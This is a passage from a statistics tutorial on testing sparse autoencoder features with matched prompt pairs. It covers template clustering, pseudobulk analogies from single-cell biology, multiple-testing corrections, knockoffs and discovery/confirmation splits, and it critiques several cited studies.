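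The same formula applies to templates. Suppose 200 pairs come from 10 templates, with 20 pairs each, and $\rho = 0.2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences, rather than the scores, of pairs from the same template. The design effect is 4.8, so the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 42 independent pairs. Subtraction removes a template's effect on F if it is the same in both conditions, but a template that makes F rise more than other templates do affects all 20 of its pairs.

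The true standard error is then $\sqrt{4.8} \approx 2.19$ times the calculated one. The test reports a difference when the mean is more than 1.96 calculated standard errors from zero, which is only 0.89 true standard errors. If the average effect over all possible templates is zero, that happens about 37% of the time. The table shows how this changes with the number of templates, again with $\rho = 0.2$:

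| Pairs | Templates | Design effect | Worth in independent pairs | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 5% |
| 200 | 100 | 1.2 | 167 | 7% |
| 200 | 40 | 1.8 | 111 | 14% |
| 200 | 10 | 4.8 | 42 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40.8 | 49 | 76% |

Ten templates provide at most as much information as $10/0.2 = 50$ independent pairs. Writing 1,800 more pairs from the same ten templates therefore adds almost no information, but it makes a false positive from the naive test much more likely.

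For SAE features, $\rho$ depends on the feature and the templates, but benchmarks give a rough idea of realistic values. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for them made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. If all groups within a benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply values of $\rho$ of about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. These values are for a single model's scores, and $\rho$ may well be lower for differences between paired scores.

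The mistake also seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correct standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Many cells, few donors

Single-cell RNA sequencing has a data problem very similar to that of SAE studies. It measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, most of the measurements are zero, and the cells come from a small number of animals or patients. Genes correspond to features, cells to tokens, and animals or patients to prompts.

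*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets. Each dataset had a matching experiment that measured the same kind of cells in bulk, which gave a reference for which genes really differed. The six methods that agreed best with the reference all combined each donor's cells into one profile, called a pseudobulk, before testing, while methods that compared individual cells did worse.

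The researchers then split untreated samples from 14 studies at random into two groups and compared the groups, which should not have differed. The cell-level methods found many more differing genes than the pseudobulk methods. In one dataset of human blood cells, ignoring which donor each cell came from produced hundreds of false discoveries. Simulations showed the same pattern as the table above, with extra donors reducing the number of false discoveries and extra cells increasing it.

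The advantage of pseudobulks depended on combining cells from the same donor. When Squair and colleagues combined random groups of cells instead, the advantage disappeared. The random groups were too similar to one another, and in one dataset 98.2% of genes varied less between them than between real donors. Likewise, an SAE researcher who averages random batches of tokens from many prompts will underestimate the variance.

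Finally, the team studied spinal cord injury in mice and used a separate imaging technique to check 19 genes that only one of two methods had flagged. Imaging confirmed five of the six genes flagged by a pseudobulk method, but only three of the 13 flagged by a Wilcoxon test on individual cells. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the larger comparison.

The false discoveries were mostly highly active genes, because ignoring donors understated the variance of those genes the most. By analogy, token-level tests probably favour SAE features that are active on many tokens, although activations may behave differently from gene counts.

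An SAE researcher can use the random split to check a planned analysis. The researcher takes only the condition B prompts, randomly splits them into two groups while keeping each template's prompts together, and runs the analysis. If far more than 5% of features have p-values below 0.05, the analysis is probably counting related measurements as independent.

Token-level results can still help to choose candidates. *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets*, a study of Behçet's disease, is a reasonable model. It compared individual cells, described the result as a discovery screen because of pseudoreplication, and then repeated the analysis with one average per donor.

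### One feature under each remedy

Suppose the 200 pairs in the running example come from ten templates, each with 20 requests of its own. F's average pair differences in the ten templates are 3.1, 2.4, 1.5, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. As before, the overall mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation across pairs is 3.0.

These figures also give an estimate of $\rho$. The ten averages have a variance of 2.15, and the variance within templates is about 7.4. Even if all templates had the same true effect, averages of 20 pairs would vary by chance, with a variance of $7.4/20 = 0.37$. The remaining 1.78 reflects real differences between templates, so $\rho$ is about $1.78/(1.78 + 7.4) \approx 0.19$.

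| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on 200 pairs | 0.21 | 0.18 to 1.02 | 0.005 |
| t-test on 10 template averages | 0.46 | −0.45 to 1.65 | 0.23 |
| Cluster-robust standard error with the usual 1.96 | 0.44 | −0.26 to 1.46 | 0.17 |
| Mixed model with a template effect | 0.46 | −0.45 to 1.65 | 0.23 |
| Sign flips by whole template | – | – | 0.24 |
| Bootstrap by whole template | 0.44 | about −0.2 to 1.5 | – |

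None of the methods that account for templates establishes a positive average effect across wordings from these data. The first row, which the earlier sections used, is valid only if the pairs are independent.

The first step in every row is to compute one score per prompt, which removes the problem of related tokens. If researchers sample several responses per prompt, they also need to average the scores across those responses. This step does not address dependence between prompts that share a template.

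**Averaging within templates** reduces the data to ten numbers for an ordinary t-test. The test assumes that the templates are independent and their averages are roughly normally distributed. With ten values, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. F rises in six templates and falls in four, and the exact 95% interval for the share of templates in which it rises is 26% to 88%. This method gives each template equal weight, so the mean may differ from the average over pairs if templates have different numbers of pairs.

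**Cluster-robust standard errors** keep all the pairs but add up the deviations within each template before squaring them. Miller gives a version for paired differences, which is equivalent to

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $d_{i,c}$ is the difference for pair $i$ in template $c$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the pairs in a template all deviate in the same direction, their sum is large. If they are unrelated, most of the deviations cancel. The templates can have different sizes, and the researcher does not need to assume a particular correlation within them.

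The formula relies on having many templates. With ten, its outer sum has only ten terms, and the variance estimate tends to be too small. For ten templates of equal size with normally distributed averages, using the formula with the usual 1.96 cutoff gives about 10% false positives instead of 5%. Multiplying the variance by 10/9 and replacing 1.96 with 2.26 corrects this, and for equal-sized templates the result is the same as a t-test on the template averages.

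**Mixed models** estimate the variation between templates. A model of the scores can include a random intercept for each template, which is its usual level of activation, and a random slope, which is how much the effect of condition in that template differs from the average. Without the random slope, the model treats the effect as equal in every template and can produce the same overconfident result as the t-test on pairs. A model of pair differences needs only one template term, because subtraction has already removed the intercepts.

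Psycholinguists have argued about how many random slopes to include. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, explains that leaving out slopes that vary produces false positives, so Barr and colleagues recommended in 2013 that models include every possible slope. But including slopes that hardly vary can reduce statistical power, and a model too complex for the data often fails to converge, meaning that the software finds no stable solution. Other researchers add only slopes that significantly improve the model, according to *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*.

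With few templates, a significance test for the template slope for condition has little power, so a non-significant result is a poor reason to drop the slope. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants in several laboratories, fixed in advance the order in which it would remove terms if its model failed to converge, starting with slopes for less central effects. A matched-prompt study can do the same, but if the template slope for condition must be removed, averaging within templates is safer than reporting the simplified model.

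Ten templates also give a poor estimate of the variation between templates. The standard deviation of the ten averages is 1.47, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.7 if the averages are normally distributed. Sparse activations violate the standard mixed model's assumption of normal errors, because most pair differences are zero.

The evidence from biology favours averaging over mixed models. Squair and colleagues tried eight mixed models designed for counts. With 500 or more cells, these did about as well as pseudobulks, but the best ones took an average of 13.5 hours per cell type even on reduced datasets, while pseudobulks took minutes. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, corrected and reran an earlier comparison, and found that pseudobulks outperformed mixed models. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states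 between conditions* (2022), which tested 18 methods, found that both approaches reduced false discoveries but that pseudobulks were better overall. A study of 16,384 features would have to fit a mixed model to each one, so template averages are a sensible default unless the design is too complicated for them.

Sign-flip tests and bootstraps have to treat each template as a unit. The sign-flip test reverses the signs of all 20 differences in a template together, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations for 10 templates. The mean is at least as far from zero as 0.6 in 246 of them, so p = 0.24. As with single pairs, the null hypothesis is that the effects are symmetric around zero. The smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, which may be too large for a study that tests thousands of features.

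The bootstrap draws ten templates with repeats allowed and keeps all the pairs in each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples questions in the same way, because paraphrases of a question are not independent. With only ten templates, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow, and here it is narrower than the interval from the t-test on template averages. No resampling method helps if F changes in only one or two templates, because the data then contain almost no information about how F behaves in other templates.

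### When templates share requests

In many studies, the researcher combines the same 20 requests with each of ten templates. The 200 pairs form groups by template and by request, but averaging within templates accounts only for the grouping by template. If one request makes F rise sharply, it raises all ten averages by about the same amount, so it barely affects the differences between them. An interval computed from these averages therefore applies to new templates with the same 20 requests.

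Psychologists encountered this problem in experiments where many people read the same words. A test across participants shows whether the result would hold for new participants, but the result may depend on the particular words used. In 1973, Herbert Clark called the practice of ignoring variation between words the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*), tests across only participants or only items produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

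Clark's remedy, min F′, combines the two tests. If $F_1$ is the squared t-statistic across templates and $F_2$ is the squared t-statistic across requests, then

$$\text{min } F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

Suppose the F statistics for templates and requests are both 6. With ten templates and 20 requests, each is significant at the 5% level, but min F′ is only 3, which is not significant (p is about 0.1). Passing both tests separately is therefore not enough to support a claim about new templates and new requests. Forster and Dickinson found that min F′ is very conservative when one source of variation is small, so it can miss real effects. A mixed model with slopes for both templates and requests is the modern alternative.

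Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, wrote that Clark had profoundly influenced the analysis of language and memory studies, but argued that researchers had often misunderstood him. Carefully matching or counterbalancing items across conditions can greatly reduce the bias of the test across participants. Matched pairs have this advantage, but matching does not remove the variation between requests in how strongly F responds to the edit, which matters for a claim about new requests.

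### Two tests of the same circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with circuits, which are small sets of a model's internal connections that are enough to perform a task. They asked whether a circuit works better on words of the same frequency level as those used to extract it, for example whether a circuit extracted with rare words works better on rare words than on common ones.

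In one task, the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. For each of five Pythia models, the researchers generated three independent sets of prompts, called draws. From each draw they extracted one circuit for each of three frequency bands, matched for word length. The nine circuits per model are not independent observations, because circuits from the same draw share test data.

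The main test used a circuit's accuracy on its own band minus its average accuracy on the other two bands. To find out how large the average advantage could be by chance, the researchers reassigned the three band labels within each draw. There are six ways to do this per draw, or $6^3 = 216$ in total. They also ran Wilcoxon tests that treated results from the same draw as independent:

| Test | Data | Models with a significant advantage |
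|---|---|---|
| Blocked permutation | Three matched bands | Pythia-410m (p ≈ 0.005, or 0.023 after correction for five models) |
| Wilcoxon | Three matched bands | None (p from 0.21 to 0.42) |
| Wilcoxon | All five conditions | Pythia-1b (p = 0.025) and Pythia-1.4b (p = 0.020) |

The two tests disagree about which models show an effect. The last row is not a fair comparison, because its two extra conditions were not matched for word length. If its p-values are uncorrected, the correction used in the first row would also raise both to about 0.06. On the matched bands, the Wilcoxon test found less evidence of an effect than the blocked test, so ignoring dependence does not always make results look more significant. This may be because relabelling within a draw keeps the same circuits and test sets, so differences in overall circuit quality or test-set difficulty add no noise to the comparison.

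Another analysis in the paper shows how treating observations from the same draw as independent can overstate significance. For a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt, the researchers added a band of very rare words, giving 18 observations per model from three draws. The Wilcoxon p-values were 0.0019 or lower for all five models. All three draws agreed, but a one-sided sign test with one result per draw cannot give a p-value below 0.125. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these Wilcoxon results exploratory. Their main result for the copying task, a small but significant advantage in all five models, comes from Wilcoxon tests on 15 comparisons from three draws, so the same objection applies to its p-values.

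Reporting both kinds of test lets readers judge how much the grouping matters. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026), a study of students' online reasoning, reported both for three correlations. One permutation test shuffled ratings separately within each task, the other kept each student's observations together, and both led to the same conclusions.

### Are the templates a sample?

Whether to treat templates as a sample depends on the claim. Suppose a company uses ten templates in its product and wants to know how F responds to new requests in those ten. Then only the variation within templates contributes to the standard error, which is $\sqrt{7.4/200} \approx 0.19$. The 95% interval for F's mean difference is 0.22 to 0.98, compared with −0.45 to 1.65 for a claim about templates in general. The same data can therefore show that F rises on average in these ten templates without showing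 that it rises on average in others.

The narrower claim has to be limited to the templates tested, as in "Across these ten wordings, F is more active on average when the request is said to come from a test". It should be reported with the average for each template, since F's activation falls in four of the ten. The broader claim, that F responds to mentions of a test, treats the templates as a sample, so they have to count as the independent units.

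Templates are rarely a random sample of possible wordings. Researchers write the ones that come to mind, and if those are all short statements at the start of a prompt, the interval may not apply to a mention of a test in the middle of a long document. Templates written by a language model can also be near copies of one another. Ten paraphrases of "This request comes from a test" may count as only one template, in which case the study provides no information about how F varies between substantially different wordings. The researcher should therefore decide which wordings count as one template before collecting activations.

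## Testing thousands of features and selecting on the same data

When there is no effect, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If a researcher tests all 16,384 features of an SAE and none responds to the edit, about $16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$ will appear significant on average. Feature F in the running example came from such a search. Even if the 200 pairs were independent and its p-value of 0.005 were valid, about 80 features would have p-values that low by chance.

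The actual number is usually somewhat lower, because features that never fire on the prompts cannot differ between conditions. But the problem remains when some effects are real. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ. Even if the tests detect all 100, they also flag about 5% of the other 9,900, so about 495 of the 595 reported features (83%) are false positives.

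Naming one feature in advance would avoid the problem, but Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts the researcher could not have specified beforehand. Such discovery means searching through many features.

### Which tests count

The family of tests includes every test that could have produced the reported result. If the researcher tried four layers with 16,384 features each and three prompt scores, the family has 16,384 × 4 × 3 = 196,608 tests, even if the write-up mentions only one layer and the maximum score. Trying a second SAE adds tests for its features. A choice made without looking at the results, such as taking the layer from an earlier study, adds no tests.

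Some choices are hard to count, such as deciding to drop the first token or exclude a strange template after seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that such decisions make the effective number of tests much larger than the number reported. It recommends fixing the analysis in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

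A study can have more than one family if the researcher defines them beforehand. *CacheScope* (2026), a paper on speeding up image and video generation, declares one family of four pre-registered hypotheses and another of 77 exploratory comparisons. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) treats all 18 combinations of six models and three interventions as one family. In a matched-prompt study, a feature named in an earlier paper could have its own family, and all the other features could form a second.

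### Four corrections

Suppose a study tests ten features and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.045 and five values above 0.1. The researcher chooses an error level of 0.1.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% significance level by the number of tests, which gives a p-value threshold of 0.01. Two features pass this threshold. The correction keeps the probability of any false positive across all the tests at or below 10%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

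The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false discoveries}}{\text{total discoveries}}\right]$$

where the fraction counts as zero if there are no discoveries. For $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, the procedure is:

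1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $i$ with $iq/m$.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than its threshold, and report all features up to that rank.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
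| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6–10 | above 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.0205 to 0.0341 |
| Features reported | | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Benjamini–Hochberg reports five features. If the fourth p-value were 0.042, it would exceed its own threshold, but the procedure would still report that feature because the fifth p-value meets its threshold.

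*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on independent tests, but its guarantee also holds under a certain kind of positive dependence. SAE features may not satisfy even this condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that duplicated features tend to activate together, which is positive dependence, but a TopK SAE also limits how many features can be active at once, so one feature can keep another from activating. Benjamini–Hochberg often works well with correlated tests in practice, but its guarantee does not cover every kind of correlation.

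The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides each Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 10.3 for 16,384. In the example, it keeps only one feature, fewer than Bonferroni. With 16,384 features, its threshold is higher than Bonferroni's only from rank 11 onwards. Bonferroni is therefore the better choice for a researcher who expects only a handful of strong features, and it also gives a stronger guarantee.

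The max-statistic permutation test learns the dependence from the data. For matched pairs it can use the sign flips described earlier:

1. Calculate every feature's t-statistic from the real pair differences.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to reverse the signs of its differences, using the same toss for all features. If pairs share a template, use one toss per template.
3. Recalculate all the t-statistics and record only the largest absolute value.
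4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and report each feature whose real t-statistic is larger in absolute value than 95% of the recorded maxima.

The probability of any false positive is then at most about 5%. Using the same toss for all features preserves the correlations between them, so ten identical features count as one. The test assumes that the differences of the unaffected features are jointly symmetric around zero.

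The max-statistic test also needs less computation than separate permutation tests with a Bonferroni correction. Separate tests would need at least 327,679 random flips to reach the corrected threshold of 0.05/16,384, while the max-statistic test needs only enough flips to locate the top 5% of the maxima.

#### What an FDR of 10% permits

Under FDR control, whether a feature passes depends on how many others pass. In *CacheScope*'s exploratory family, 62 of the 77 p-values were below 0.05, and Benjamini–Hochberg kept 61. The one it dropped was 0.043, just above its threshold of $62 \times 0.05/77 \approx 0.040$. For F to pass at the same level with p = 0.005, at least 1,639 of the 16,384 features, including F, would have to pass.

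Duplicate features can make a list selected by FDR misleading. Suppose 90 reported features are near-copies of one feature that really responds. At an FDR of 10%, the list could also include about ten false positives, which is ten mistakes for one distinct finding. False positives can also be copies of one another, in which case most studies would have no false positives and a few would have many.

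### The cost in pairs

Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. For a paired Cohen's d of size $d$, the approximate number of independent pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}}}{d}\right)^2$$

where $z_{\text{threshold}}$ is the number of standard errors the mean must be from zero to count as significant, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for 80% power. With $d = 0.3$, one pre-named feature needs $((1.96 + 0.84)/0.3)^2 \approx 87$ pairs. Under Bonferroni, the number increases with the size of the family:

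| Tests in the family | Threshold for p | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 87 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 208 |
| 2,000 | 0.000025 | 284 |
| 16,384 | 0.0000031 | 337 |
| 196,608 | 0.00000025 | 399 |

A t-test needs a slightly larger sample. Correcting for the first hundred tests more than doubles the required sample size, but going from one layer and one score to all twelve combinations adds only 18%. Leaving tests out of the family therefore gains little.

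Allowing for dependence between features also reduces the number of pairs needed only modestly. If every feature had nine exact copies, the max-statistic test would in effect correct for about 1,638 features instead of 16,384. The required t-statistic would fall from about 4.67 to 4.17, which would reduce the number of pairs by 17%.

These figures apply to independent pairs. The ten templates in the previous section's example could never be equivalent to more than 50 independent pairs, which is too few to test even one feature named in advance.

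#### Features that rarely fire

An exact sign-flip test on $k$ non-zero pairs cannot give a p-value below $2/2^k$. To meet the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features, a feature needs at least 20 non-zero pairs, all with differences in the same direction. A feature that fires on 1% of prompts will have at most about seven non-zero pairs out of 337. A study would need at least 1,000 pairs to expect 20 non-zero ones, and one moderately large difference in the other direction could still raise the p-value above the threshold.

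With only ten templates, a test that flips whole templates cannot give a p-value below about 0.002. No feature can therefore pass a Bonferroni correction, and none can pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 unless at least 640 features reach that minimum.

The researcher can make the family of tests smaller by removing features before testing, as long as the filter doesn't use information about which condition each prompt belongs to. A filter passes this check if swapping the A and B labels within any pair cannot change which features remain. Filtering by firing rate across all prompts passes, as does filtering by the number of non-zero differences. Keeping features that fire often in condition A fails. Keeping the 2,000 features with the largest absolute mean differences and then correcting for only 2,000 tests also fails, because the filter has already selected the most extreme results.

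If a firing-rate filter reduces 16,384 features to 2,000, the number of pairs needed to detect $d = 0.3$ falls from 337 to 284. But the filter also removes rare features, including any that fire only when a prompt mentions a test. Carlson removes only features that never fire in the dataset. He avoids filtering by how well features predict an outcome or treatment, partly because this would give researchers another choice to manipulate.

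### Choosing and measuring on the same prompts

Circular analysis means using the same data to select a result and to estimate its size. Suppose a study tests 16,384 features on 50 pairs, and none of them responds to the edit. The standard error of each standardized effect is $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. If the features are independent and their estimates roughly normal, the largest estimate will be about four standard errors above zero, or near 0.57. An ordinary 95% interval for that feature would run from about 0.29 to 0.85, although its expected estimate in 50 new pairs would be zero.

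A feature's estimated effect can still be exaggerated after its p-value is corrected. Suppose the true effect is 0.3. With 50 pairs, the estimate must be at least 4.67 standard errors from zero, or 0.66, to pass the Bonferroni threshold, which is more than twice the true value. With 337 pairs, the minimum is about 0.25, so the feature can pass without much exaggeration.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* reports very large effects that raise this concern, with an average Cohen's d of 5.11 for specialist features in GPT-2 Small and 7.22 in Gemma 2 9B. The author selected specialists by counting how many texts inside and outside a category activated each feature at 5 or above, then used Cohen's d to compare each specialist's mean activation on its category with its mean on texts about other topics. The post does not mention separate texts for the second step,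 so the author apparently selected and measured features on the same texts.

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain values this large. Each form of a topic has about 34 texts, and the comparison set has about 590. If scores were normally distributed, the best of 24,576 unrelated features would reach a d of only about 0.7. The specialists almost certainly do distinguish their categories, but the selection rule makes it hard to tell how well.

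The rule favours features that are nearly inactive outside the category, and this low activity also makes the pooled standard deviation small. Suppose a feature has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 on the 34 texts, and is zero on the other 590. The pooled standard deviation is 2.3 and d is 8.7. With two groups of equal size, the same feature would have a d of 2.8. The author describes Gemma's specialists as moderately more selective, mainly because of a few categories. To test this, one could choose the specialists on half of the matched sets and calculate d on the other half.

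### Discovery and confirmation sets

Such a split works for matched pairs too. Before looking at any activations, the researcher randomly assigns whole templates to a discovery set or a confirmation set. The researcher uses the discovery set to try layers and scores, read examples and choose features, then writes down a short list of features, with the expected direction and the exact test for each. Only those tests are run on the confirmation set, and the multiple-testing correction covers only the features on the list.

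Splitting by pair instead of by template would let some features pass for the wrong reason. If "A grader will score the reply" appears in both sets, a feature for the word "grader" can pass in both. If the claim also covers new requests, the two sets should not share requests either.

Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts, applying Benjamini–Hochberg separately within each task, and estimated effects on another 1,755. They do not seem to have split the prompts by template. The capital cities task combines 51 countries with 20 templates to give 1,020 prompts, which they divided into 832 and 188. Since 188 is a multiple of neither 51 nor 20, at least one template and one country must appear in both parts. The estimates therefore apply to new prompts of the same kind, but are weaker evidence about new wordings. They mention inference over template clusters as a possible extension.

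#### Is it better to split or to correct?

Suppose one feature has a true effect of 0.3, no other feature responds, and the study has 337 independent pairs. Testing all 16,384 features on all the pairs with a Bonferroni correction detects that feature 80% of the time. The alternative is to rank the features on half of the pairs and test the top 20 on the other half. The feature reaches the top 20 about 75% of the time and then passes the second test about 81% of the time, so the overall power is about 60%. Splitting would need about 430 pairs to reach 80% power.

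Correcting for multiple comparisons on all the data is better if the researcher fixed the layer, score and test in advance. Splitting the data is better if the search involved choices that nobody can count, such as reading examples and rejecting features that looked uninteresting. Splitting also gives an effect estimate free of selection bias, provided the researcher reports every feature selected on the first part of the data, not only those that pass the test on the second.

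Splitting works poorly with few templates. Ten templates leave five for confirmation, too few for a sign-flip test to reach the 0.05 level. Twenty leave ten, which is enough to test up to 25 features under Bonferroni if each feature's average difference has the same direction in all ten templates. When only one feature is tested, a rise in nine of the ten is enough to reach significance with the sign test (p = 0.02).

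The confirmation set works only once. If the first list of features fails and the researcher chooses another, the researcher has used that set to select features.

### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the FDR with a different method. Enkhbayar looks for features related to sentiment in 4,096 film-review sentences, using an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The method requires more texts than features, so Enkhbayar keeps only the 512 features with the highest average activation, selected without using the sentiment labels.

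For each feature, the method generates a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other features but no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. A regression then predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that shrinks most coefficients. Each feature gets the statistic

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is its knockoff's. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values are due to chance. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

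$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features could have had a value of −0.158 or lower, since $(1 + 11)/129 \approx 0.093$ and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

#### Does the guarantee hold?

The guarantee holds only if swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs from a Gaussian model, which matches only means and covariances. SAE activations are far from Gaussian. For example, the feature with the third-highest $W$ fires on only 5.2% of the sentences, while its knockoff is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. The regression may treat two such variables differently even if neither is related to sentiment.

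According to the introduction, the guarantee holds without assuming normality, but the abstract mentions the Gaussian approximation. A simulation could show how much this mismatch matters by generating artificial labels from a known subset of the features, running the method and counting the false discoveries. The study reports no such check. Its results also come from a single random seed, and new knockoffs could lead to a different selection.

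#### What do the 129 features show?

The FDR is the proportion of discoveries that are false, averaged over repeated studies. An FDR of 10% is compatible with no false discoveries in nine studies and only false discoveries in the tenth. Enkhbayar suggests that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false, but even a valid FDR guarantee would not establish that.

A feature can fail the test and still carry a signal. The study's figures suggest that some of the 383 unselected features do, although Enkhbayar also concludes that these features, about 75% of the 512, represent noise or spurious correlations. Their mean $W$ is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.089, so the mean is about 2.4 standard errors above zero if the features are independent. If all 383 were noise, removing the highest values should have pushed the mean below zero.

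The study reports two more figures to support the selection. The mean $W$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the mean absolute $W$ of the rest, and Cohen's d between the two groups is 1.79. Both figures are circular because the groups were themselves defined by $W$. Splitting 512 random numbers from a normal distribution at the same point would give a ratio of about 2 and, by the same formula, a Cohen's d of about 2.7. The reported d is therefore not evidence of a real separation.

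The most negative values also do not identify "misleading" features, as Enkhbayar argues. Negative values are expected by chance, and the method uses them to estimate the number of false positives. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the training sentences. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls for comparing performance on held-out data with a relevant baseline before claiming that features predict something.

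Finally, knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the label once the other 511 features are known, while a matched-pair study tests whether the feature's mean differs between the two sides of the pairs. If two identical features both rise with positive sentiment, both have a mean difference, but neither adds information once the other is known. A feature with no mean difference can also add information. Suppose one feature responds to sentiment plus sentence length, and another to length alone. The second may have the same mean in positive and negative reviews, but it improves the prediction because the regression can use it to subtract length from the first. A list of features selected with knockoffs therefore cannot replace a list of features with different means.

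### Allowing a few false positives

Carlson's method does compare means. It controls the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, for a $k$ the researcher chooses in advance. With $k = 1$, this is the same kind of guarantee the Bonferroni correction gives.

Carlson uses an SAE for a Gemma model to analyse texts written by participants in economics experiments. Each text's score for a feature records only whether the feature fires on any token. For each feature, the method compares the share of treatment texts in which it fires with the share of control texts. A bootstrap sets the threshold. Each repetition multiplies every text's deviation from the average by a random number, which is the same for all features, and records the $k$-th largest test statistic. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these values. As in the max-statistic test, sharing the random numbers preserves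 the correlations between features. A further step can lower the threshold after the first discoveries.

The number of discoveries at the 5% level shows what each part of the method contributes:

| Texts | Number of texts | Features tested | Bonferroni | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 97 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
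| Opinions on why someone joined a political campaign | 879 | 4,697 | – | 5 | 15 |

Allowing for correlations adds only nine discoveries in the first experiment and none in the second. Most of the gain comes from tolerating up to four false positives. The same $k$ gives much weaker support to short lists, because four false positives would be 2.5% of a list of 162 but 24% of a list of 17.

Carlson also describes how to limit the share of false discoveries in a particular study, not just the average share across studies. The researcher adds the next-strongest features to the list and assumes that they are all false. The 162 discoveries could include up to four false ones, so adding 13 features raises the maximum to 17 out of 175, or 9.7%. The researcher could then report 175 features with 95% confidence that no more than 10% are false. The list of 17 features could not meet this standard because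 four false discoveries would be more than 10% of it.

The proofs apply to large samples and small $k$. One of their conditions is that $k^8 \log^5(pn)/n$, up to a constant, approaches zero as the number of texts $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow. For the campaign experiment with $k = 5$, this expression is about 360 million. Such conditions are often stricter than necessary, but the theorem alone gives little evidence that the method works at this sample size. Carlson therefore recommends placebo tests, in which researchers randomly assign texts to fake treatment groups and check whether the method makes too many discoveries. In the campaign experiment, $k could exceed 1,700 before the method made too many.

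The method could be adapted to matched prompts by using pair differences and drawing one random number per template. Randomly reversing the signs of all of a template's differences together would provide the placebo test. But the yes-or-no score would miss a feature that fires on every prompt and is stronger in condition A. The number of discoveries also overstates the number of distinct findings. In a fourth experiment, on emails that some participants wrote with ChatGPT's help, three of the discovered features responded to the same opening phrase, "I hope this email finds you well".

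## What a reliable difference does not show about a feature

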